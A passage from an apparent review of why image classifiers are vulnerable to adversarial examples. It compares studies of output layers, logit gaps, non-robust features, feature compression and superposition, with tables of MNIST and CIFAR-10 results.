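Li and colleagues tried to separate the causes by retraining small networks. Their basic model had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units and trained on MNIST for ten epochs. They chose FGSM, a weak attack, because a strong one might have pushed every accuracy curve to zero and hidden the differences.

The weight-decay experiment described earlier separated the confidence curves but not the accuracy curves. Li and colleagues summarise it in their conference slides as "Not conclusive at the accuracy level". This may be because the penalty shrinks the logit gap and its gradient by the same factor. In that case, by the first-order estimate, the label flips at the same $\epsilon$ as it would without the penalty, and only the confidence falls.

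They then replaced the softmax and cross-entropy with a separate sigmoid for each class and binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as its own yes-or-no question. They had predicted that confidence under attack would fall once the probabilities no longer had to sum to 1, and it did. The sigmoid network was more accurate than the softmax network when the attack size $\epsilon$ was below about 0.1, and less accurate when it was above.

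Li and colleagues explain the crossover in terms of probabilities. With a softmax, any probability the true class loses has to go to another class, which speeds up the attack early on. Later, a wrong class can gain probability only by taking it from the other classes, which slows the attack down. This may describe the confidence curves well, but the label depends only on the order of the logits. The accuracy curves can therefore cross only if the two networks have different weights or the attack moves their images in different directions.

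The directions do differ. For the sigmoid network, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-\sigma(z_y))\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} \sigma(z_k)\,\nabla_x z_k.$$

Suppose the sigmoid network gives the true class a logit of 2, its closest rival −4 and the others far lower values. FGSM then gives a weight of 0.119 to lowering the true logit but only 0.018 to raising the rival's. With a softmax, lowering the true logit always gets the same weight as raising all the others combined. FGSM is therefore poorly suited to closing the sigmoid network's logit gap, which could make that network look more robust to small perturbations even if its adversarial examples are just as close to the original inputs. This wouldn't explain why it did worse against larger perturbations, and the curves don't show how much of the difference between the networks comes from this weighting. Attacking the logit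 gap in both networks would remove the difference in weighting.

The third experiment changed the final layer more drastically. Li and colleagues used two "heads" that have no linear weights and no requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Each head stores a set of patterns per class and scores an image by how close its features $h(x)$ are to them. In the probabilistic neural network (PNN), the similarity to a stored pattern $\mu$ is

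$$K = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x) - \mu \rVert}{4s^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is a fixed width. If a class has only one pattern, $K$ is simply its probability. The density estimator (DE) learns a separate width for each feature.

Li and colleagues tested both heads on fully connected layers and on convolutional ones. As $\epsilon$ grew, accuracy settled at a clearly higher level than with an ordinary final layer, while confidence kept falling. DE was slightly more accurate than PNN but much more confident. They conclude that linearity and the sum-to-1 requirement together have a stronger effect than either alone.

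That conclusion needs a fourth kind of network, one with stored patterns followed by a softmax. The experiment included only linear weights with a softmax, linear weights with sigmoids, and stored patterns without the sum-to-1 requirement. Without the fourth, the gain could come entirely from the stored patterns. The layers below the head also kept their linear weights, so the experiment removed only the last of several linear steps.

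All three experiments used one small dataset and a one-step attack, and none of them excludes gradient masking. This matters most for the new heads, PNN and DE, because an attack by Tramèr and colleagues removed almost all the apparent robustness of another distance-based output layer. The PNN and DE curves are not good evidence of robustness until these heads have withstood a similar attack.

Li and colleagues also kept the softmax and changed the data. MNIST classifiers became less robust as they had to distinguish more digits, even with a fixed total of 10,000 training images. Each added class is another possible wrong answer, so the first-order estimate cannot rise if the other logits stay the same.

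Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on three artificial problems with 11 classes each. The network that sorted random images by brightness was the most robust, followed by the one that recognised ImageNet objects and then the one that recognised photo-editing styles. All three networks had the same output function, so it can't account for the differences in robustness. They conclude that the geometry of the classes is the more direct cause, and that the statistical factors mostly magnify the effect, especially the networks' confidence in their mistakes.

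### What happens to the logits of a robust network

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the gaps between logits on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The network still becomes more robust because the gradients shrink much more than the gaps do. For example, if the gap falls from 12 to 4 while the sum of the gradient's absolute values falls from 600 to 40, the first-order estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The gradients of different classes also become slightly more aligned, so a perturbation that lowers the true class's logit tends to lower the others too.

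They attribute the narrower gaps to the cross-entropy loss. A network makes more mistakes on attacked images, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so lower confidence reduces the loss.

Two simple methods shrink the logits directly, so they can test whether this makes a network robust without training on attacked images. Label smoothing replaces the one-hot target with a softer one. With a smoothing parameter $\alpha$ of 0.2 and ten classes, the target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the others. Logit squeezing keeps the one-hot target and adds a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the size of the logits. The table shows MNIST networks trained with these methods, with and without Gaussian noise added to the training images. The attack is 40-step PGD with a limit of 0.3.

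| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing ($\alpha = 0.75$) | 99.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Logit squeezing ($\beta = 2$) | 64.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Noise alone | 99.09% | 11.24% | 17.52% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.23% | 78.35% | 79.60% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 99.21% | 79.13% | 78.36% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% | 93.9% |

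Label smoothing alone shrank the gradients, but it also narrowed the gaps, which cancelled the benefit. Adding noise shrank the gradients much further. The noise was large, with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, and it changes the inputs, so these gains don't come from the output targets alone.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with logit squeezing and noise seemed more robust than an adversarially trained one. It kept 52.30% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.84% for the adversarially trained network. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 40.94%, an 11-point loss that reversed the ranking. Shafahi and colleagues accept that it is the less robust of the two under such strong attacks, but they describe the effect of the extra steps as not substantial.

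### Copying the logits of a robust network

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues tested more directly whether logit size matters. They confirmed that adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks have smaller top logits and smaller gaps between logits. On CIFAR-10, many gaps were close to zero and few exceeded 5.

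Within a robust network, the images with large gaps were the ones that survived attacks, so we shouldn't conclude that a small gap protects an image. In an ordinary network, a large gap did not indicate that an image was safe. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), a medical imaging paper, similarly describes distance to the boundary as useful for flagging vulnerable samples only in robust models.

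Seguin and colleagues then trained student networks to reproduce the logits of a robust teacher on clean images. They altered the teacher's logits in various ways to find out which information the student needed. They used two versions of the APGD attack, one with cross-entropy loss and one with the logit-based DLR loss.

| What the student copied | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
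| The robust teacher's logits, unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| The same values, with all but the top class shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| As above, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The robust teacher's values in an ordinary teacher's class order | 87.86% | 0.00% |

The last student learned from logits with the same sizes and gaps as the robust teacher's, so a softmax would have given them the same spread of confidence. Only the assignment of values to classes differed, and the student had no robustness. This is strong evidence against the idea that a network is fragile simply because its outputs are too confident or its logits too large.

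The third row is more surprising. The robust teacher misclassified about 20% of the training images, and a student trained only on the teacher's top predictions kept some robustness. Correcting the mistaken labels removed nearly all of that robustness. The mistakes evidently carried information about which classes the teacher represented as similar.

These students also bear on the claim that training through a softmax makes networks fragile. Seguin and colleagues trained them to match their teachers' logits with an L1 loss, which penalises absolute differences and doesn't involve a softmax. The students in the last two rows were still fragile, so leaving the softmax out of a student's own loss was not enough to make it robust. The teachers had trained with a softmax, and its influence may have survived in the targets. But the first student became fairly robust without training on any attacked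 images, so the targets a network is trained to match can affect how easily its logits move.

### Error that grows in proportion to the attack

Cubuk and colleagues approached the question through the distribution of logit gaps across many images. They measured how much accuracy a model loses at each perturbation size and found that, for small attacks, the loss follows

$$\text{lost accuracy} \approx A\,\epsilon^B.$$

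With FGSM and PGD, the exponent $B$ was between 0.9 and 1.3 for linear models, small fully connected and convolutional networks, and large ImageNet networks. Even a network that had memorised random labels for MNIST had an exponent of 1.2 on its training images. An attack aimed at the least likely class gave higher exponents, about 1.8 to 2.5. The ImageNet networks lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy at an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a fifth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

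Their explanation starts from the first-order estimate. In over 95% of successful FGSM attacks with $\epsilon$ below 50 on the same scale, the runner-up was the first class to overtake the winner. If the attack closes the gap between these two classes at an average rate of $s$ per unit of $\epsilon$, it changes the prediction for images whose gap is below $s\epsilon$. If gaps near zero are neither especially rare nor especially common, the share of such images is about $Cs\epsilon$ for some constant $C$. The lost accuracy is then proportional to $\epsilon$, so the exponent is 1.

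Cubuk and colleagues found this property in every trained network they examined, and they show that logits drawn independently at random have it too. They conclude that adversarial examples come mainly from networks' "inherent uncertainty" about their predictions (many images have small gaps between logits) rather than from depth or the number of inputs.

The measurements are useful, but we can't identify a cause from the exponent, because fragile and robust networks share it. Suppose $C$ is 0.02. An attack with $\epsilon = 1$ then flips 10% of images if $s$ is 5 and 1% if $s$ is 0.5, though the exponent is 1 in both networks. The difference comes from the multiplier $Cs$, and $s$ is the slope that the linear explanation is about. The argument also assumes that the logits respond linearly to a small attack, so it supplements the linear explanation more than it replaces it.

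They also tried to widen the gaps by penalising uncertain outputs, which raises confidence, whereas label smoothing lowers it. The gaps widened, and the networks became more resistant to attacks that used their gradients, but not significantly more resistant to black-box attacks, which don't use them. We would expect this if the more confident softmax had mostly made the gradients harder to use.

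### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Xuan and colleagues also trained transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, at different softmax temperatures. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased accuracy under PGD, which attacked through the probabilities, from 0% to 86.99%. Accuracy under C&W, which used the logits, barely changed, from 31.97% to 31.84%. Neither set of figures measures how robust these networks are, because this C&W attack missed many adversarial examples, as it had with their ResNet-50.

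Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, kept the softmax but trained the network with reinforcement learning. For each image, the network picks a class at random, half the time according to its probabilities and half the time with equal chance for every class, and gets a reward if the class is right.

Averaged over the guesses, each image's update to the weights is the cross-entropy update multiplied by the chance of guessing correctly, which is $0.5\,p_y + 0.05$ for ten classes. So this method changes how much each image counts and adds randomness, but it does not change the output function.

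The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The attacks use different settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Attack | Cross-entropy training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Targeted APGD | 13.58% | 13.73% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 11.96% |
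| Examples made on the cross-entropy network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The network trained with reinforcement learning had an advantage of about 50 points over the ordinary network under PGD, but almost none under the other attacks. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them. During PGD, successive gradients of the ordinary network had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the attack kept moving in a consistent direction. In the network trained with reinforcement learning, the cosine similarity was about −0.2 and the gradients were much smaller.

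Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more durable advantage. Accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy was 36.27%, compared with 24.87% for ordinary adversarial training, and the combination was also more accurate under Square Attack and on transferred examples. This is some evidence that the training objective can change the logits themselves. But the reinforcement-learning networks were trained for 2,000 epochs and the others for 100, which could explain part of the gain.

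### A design that would settle more

The following experiment is a proposal, not a published result. It would combine the useful parts of the studies above and close the gaps they leave.

One experiment is to train the same architecture on the same dataset, such as a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with several output layers: softmax with cross-entropy, softmax with squared error, softmax at a high temperature, and separate sigmoids. Each version is trained from several random starting points, and training stops at similar clean accuracy. An adversarially trained network is included to check that the attacks succeed less often against a network that is actually robust.

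We can then attack every network with many small steps, once using its own probabilities and once using its logit gaps, targeting each wrong class in turn. For each image, we can record the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class and compare it with the first-order estimate. Finally, we can test every network on adversarial examples made for the others. These can reveal weaknesses that direct attacks miss, but if they fail, the reason may be that the networks learned different features.

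| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The networks differ only under attacks through the probabilities | The output layer masks gradients |
| Labels flip at the same perturbation sizes, but confidence differs | The output function affects only confidence |
| The networks still differ under logit-gap and transferred attacks | Training through the output layer has changed the logits |
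| Labels flip close to the first-order estimate | Gaps and slopes account for the vulnerability at this distance |
| Labels flip well below the first-order estimate | Curvature in the logits makes the network more fragile |

More than one of these results could hold at once. For instance, a network's prediction might flip close to the first-order estimate, and its logits might still be steep because of the loss used in training.

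The attacks also need a control, such as a copy of one trained network with its logits multiplied by 100. The copy has exactly the same adversarial examples as the original, so a sound attack on the logit gap should flip the labels of both at the same perturbation sizes. If it doesn't, the attack depends on the scale of the logits, and that could also explain differences between the other networks.

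## Why do networks learn logits that are so easy to move?

An image is easy to attack when its logit gap is small and the slopes are steep. The linear explanation takes those slopes as given, and an output-layer explanation can at most identify a loss that encourages them. Neither explains why a trained network responds so strongly to patterns that people don't notice. Other theories disagree about whether this sensitivity comes from overfitting, the data, or the way networks store what they learn.

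### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin, who had rejected the argument from the number of inputs, proposed that training tilts the boundary. Their reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points straight from one average to the other. Suppose another linear classifier's weight vector makes an angle $\delta$ with that one, and its boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages $i$ and $j$. Each average then lies at a distance of

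$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert i - j \rVert \cos\delta$$

from the boundary. At $\delta = 0$ an attacker has to go halfway to the other class, and as $\delta$ approaches a right angle the distance shrinks to nothing.

A classifier tilted in this way can still be almost as accurate as before if it tilts towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Turning the weight vector towards the second direction, from 9° to 81° away from the first, changes the predicted labels of only 0.2% of the points. It also brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

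Tanay and Griffin trained a linear support vector machine on the 3s and 7s from MNIST, using seven strengths of penalty on large weights, and found that the penalty controlled the angle. The angle was 0.048 of a right angle with the strongest penalty and 0.92 with the weakest. At 0.92, the class averages are about an eighth of the greatest possible distance from the boundary. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty, so some of the tilt helped the classifier on new digits and the rest was overfitting. As overfitting increased, the weights began to look like random noise and the perturbations became harder to see.

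In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem with 5% noise images, the angle reached 0.97 of a right angle without the penalty, and the perturbation looked as meaningless as the one that fooled GoogLeNet. They therefore suggest that overfitting causes a nonlinear kind of tilting in deep networks, but they didn't test this hypothesis on a deep network.

If they are right, better regularisation should help, but they found that it has to act on the pixels. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the best penalty gave a test error of 1.2% and an angle of 0.95 of a right angle. After PCA whitening, which rescales every independent direction of variation, an imperceptible change of around $10^{-18}$ was enough to flip a label. Random noise could fool that classifier too, so it isn't a good model of an ordinary network. A deep network's later layers work on learned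 features, so a penalty on their weights may likewise do little to control how the logits respond to pixels.

A tilted linear classifier is still linear, and FGSM fools it for the reason given in 2014. Tilting explains where the harmful weights come from, and the loss may contribute to the tilt. In the low-rank argument of Nar and colleagues, cross-entropy training tilts the boundary along directions in which the data don't vary at all.

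### Patterns that predict the label but that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the fragile patterns also work on new images, which would make overfitting a poor explanation. The paper defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive, and robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that is not robust is called a non-robust feature.

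A made-up example with two inputs shows why a classifier would rely on a feature that is easy to reverse. The first input averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Scaled to unit variance, the two are equally useful, with an average $y f(x)$ of 0.71, but an attacker can reverse the second with a change just over 0.1 and needs a change of more than 1 to reverse the first.

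Ilyas and colleagues analyse classes of this kind, with means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier uses the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which here are 1 and 10.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Distance from a class average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First input only | 84% | 1.00 |
| Both inputs, most accurate weights | 92% | 0.20 |

So the gain in accuracy costs four fifths of the distance. The weight vector has tilted towards a direction of low variance, as in Tanay and Griffin's theory, but this time for a good reason. For robust training, Ilyas and colleagues prove that the learned covariance becomes

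$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the size of the attack. The classifier then treats every direction as noisier than it is, and narrow directions lose the most weight. With $\lambda = 4$, chosen only for illustration, the example's accuracy falls back to 85% and the distance recovers to 0.95.

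### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A slightly altered photo of a dog might be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

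| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network couldn't have learned much from the visible content of the images, because the labels had been assigned at random. In a published reply, Goh found that the perturbations leak a little information about robust features, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy.

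Leakage is less of a worry in the last row, where every image of a given class received the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and do worse than guessing on clean photographs. The trained network classified 43.7% of clean photographs correctly, so the perturbations must have carried patterns that help to classify real images.

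In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each original image, they adjusted an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network gave the two nearly the same features. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one to make the images, the result was good accuracy but almost no robustness. This counts against accounts that attribute adversarial examples mainly to the training loss, because they changed the images but not the training method.

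Researchers disagree about how far the robustness goes. *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), in which networks trained on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. The experiment with wrong labels has held up better. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even initially sceptical researchers replicated and extended the results.

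Non-robust features would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. But Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a network trained on those couldn't learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

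The theory fits the linear explanation easily. For a linear feature with weights $w$, the worst attack lowers the average of $y f(x)$ by $\epsilon \sum |w_i|$, the same sum that Goodfellow and colleagues started from. The theory also explains why training produces those weights. It conflicts with the idea that deep networks are fragile only because they overfit, since patterns that exist only in the training images wouldn't help on new ones.

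### Using a small part of the evidence

Gao and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the classifier rather than the data. They argue that a network bases its decision on a small part of the available evidence, a tendency they call feature compression, so an attacker only has to change that part.

Their simplest theorem concerns $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label and with coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. Any two points are at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates any change up to about half that distance, which is about 71 for $d = 10{,}000$. Suppose instead that a linear network outputs exactly 1 for the correct class of each point and 0 for all the others. A perturbation with a typical length of about 2 changes its answer, however large $d$ is.

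A class's weight vector must be perpendicular to the other $d - 1$ points to output zero on them, which leaves only one direction. When $d = 10{,}000$, the class's own point has a length of about 100 but extends only about 1 unit in that direction, so an attacker can cancel this component by moving the point about 1 unit.

The robust and the fragile classifier are both linear, since picking the nearest point $x_i$ is the same as picking the largest value of $x_i^\top x - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x_i \rVert^2$, which is a linear score. The fragile classifier is fragile because it has to output exact ones and zeros. The theorem is also no reason to replace cross-entropy with squared error, because squared error on 0-and-1 targets would lead a linear network without constants to exactly this fragile solution.

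Gao and colleagues prove a similar gap for two classes with $2^d$ points, again assuming exact outputs. For this case, they also compared the theory with networks trained on cross-entropy. With $d = 12$, 20 of 50 linear networks fitted the training data perfectly, and 18 of those learned weights close to the predicted ones. Those 18 networks were on average 0.36 times as robust as the best classifier, close to the predicted 0.33.

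For nonlinear networks the argument is only approximate. Consider the straight line from an image to the nearest image of another class, and let $\theta$ be the angle between that line and the gradient of the logit gap. Moving along the line changes the gap at only $\cos\theta$ times the rate that moving along the gradient would. If the gradient's length stays roughly constant, then

$$\frac{\text{distance along the gradient}}{\text{distance along the line}} \approx \text{average of } |\cos\theta|.$$

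In high dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the ratio can be tiny.

They checked this on a handful of images. For each of five handwritten 7s, they made a matching 1 by erasing part of the top stroke, and took half the distance between the two as the smallest change that would fool a person. The attack needed between 25% and 82% of that distance, and the prediction was close for four of the five. Getting Inception-ResNet-v2, a large ImageNet classifier, to label a springer spaniel as an Afghan hound took 6% to 8%, against predictions of 3% to 8%. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because photographs of two different dogs also differ in pose and background, so half the distance between them isn't the smallest change a person would notice.

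The calculation depends on the logits staying close to their tangent plane, so feature compression is better seen as a version of the linear explanation than as a rival to it. Gao and colleagues attribute fragility more to the gradient's angle than to its length. But if the logit gap has to change by a fixed amount between two given images, halving the cosine of that angle doubles the gradient's length, so the two descriptions are mostly equivalent.

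They have a better objection to the common argument that the contrast between random noise and deliberate attacks supports the linear explanation. In their first problem, a deliberate attack is about $\sqrt{d}$ times more efficient than noise against both the best classifier and the network, so the contrast can't explain why the network is more fragile.

They also doubt that non-robust features are a separate kind of feature. In their two-class theorem, the pattern the network uses is one part of a robust feature, so removing it from the data would be a mistake. The experiment with wrong labels shows that the perturbations carry useful information about the classes, but that information could also be part of a robust feature.

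### More features than dimensions

In superposition, features overlap because they outnumber the layer's dimensions, so activating one also slightly activates others. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others and has a dot product of 0.05 with each. If an attacker activates each of these by 0.1, the target rises by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. On ordinary images, most features are inactive, so the interference stays small. This sum over hidden features has the same form as the sum over pixels in a linear model.

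Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. The more often the features were zero, the more of them the network stored, and the easier it was to disrupt the reconstruction. Vulnerability dipped only when the features formed opposite pairs. They also ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. The ordinary network in their comparison had about twice as much interference as the robust one. The first result doesn't isolate superposition completely, because changing how often features are zero also changes the data.

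They couldn't control superposition in a real network, so they measured it indirectly in ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders did better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage, a clean image activated 126 features on average, a PGD example 351, and an FGSM example only 128. The comparison didn't include images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations, so some of the increase under PGD may come from the inputs being unusual rather than adversarial.

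Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a cleaner test. Each of their network's inputs is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. An attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label, which they can calculate exactly. The network is linear, is trained with cross-entropy, and passes everything through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. PGD found adversarial examples for this network, but found none in 1,000 attempts at each attack size when the layer had as many dimensions as classes.

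Both networks are linear and both train through a softmax, so neither property can explain the difference. This is one of the best-controlled results on either side of the dispute, though it comes from an artificial problem. PGD perturbations also had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction predicted from the interference. This second result is less informative than it looks, because the predicted direction is just the gradient of a logit gap, which a good attack on any linear model should find, with or without superposition.

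Interference also explains why attacks transfer between networks in this setting. When the inputs were independent, networks arranged their features differently from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between inputs forced nearly the same arrangement each time, and 98% transferred.

They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the logits. An attack that changes the prediction from truck to car also moves the logits for horse and ship. They measured how well the overlap between the class weight vectors predicts these side effects.

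| Dimensions before the ten logits | Clean accuracy | Correlation between predicted and measured side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Interference clearly shapes the attacks when the layer is very narrow. When the layer has ten dimensions, interference predicts little about the attacks, but attacks still succeeded (the correlation includes only successful ones). Adversarial examples therefore don't require overlap between the class vectors, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient. Earlier layers could contain superposition that this measurement misses.

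In a network without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability in this way. Tanay and Griffin found that a penalty on pixel weights did the opposite, so the effect of a penalty seems to depend on where it acts. However, the correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not the size of the perturbation it needs.

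### Which of these theories compete with the linear explanation?

All of them conflict with the strong claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not with the weaker claim that logits often stay close enough to their tangent plane for many small changes to add up. Stevinson and colleagues' network without compression is a counterexample to the strong claim, as was Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem. Stevinson and colleagues say their work refines the linear explanation. In their account, linearity lets gradient attacks work, and the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

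The theories disagree more sharply with one another. If the fragile patterns are in the data, a larger network with room for every feature should still learn them because they improve accuracy, but if superposition is the main cause, the extra room should make the network more robust. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could be consistent with the experiment on wrong labels, because the perturbations may activate mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, and a new network could learn from those mixtures. To test the role of superposition, researchers would need to reduce it in a real image classifier without changing the data or the training loss, and then measure how large a perturbation it takes to change the label.
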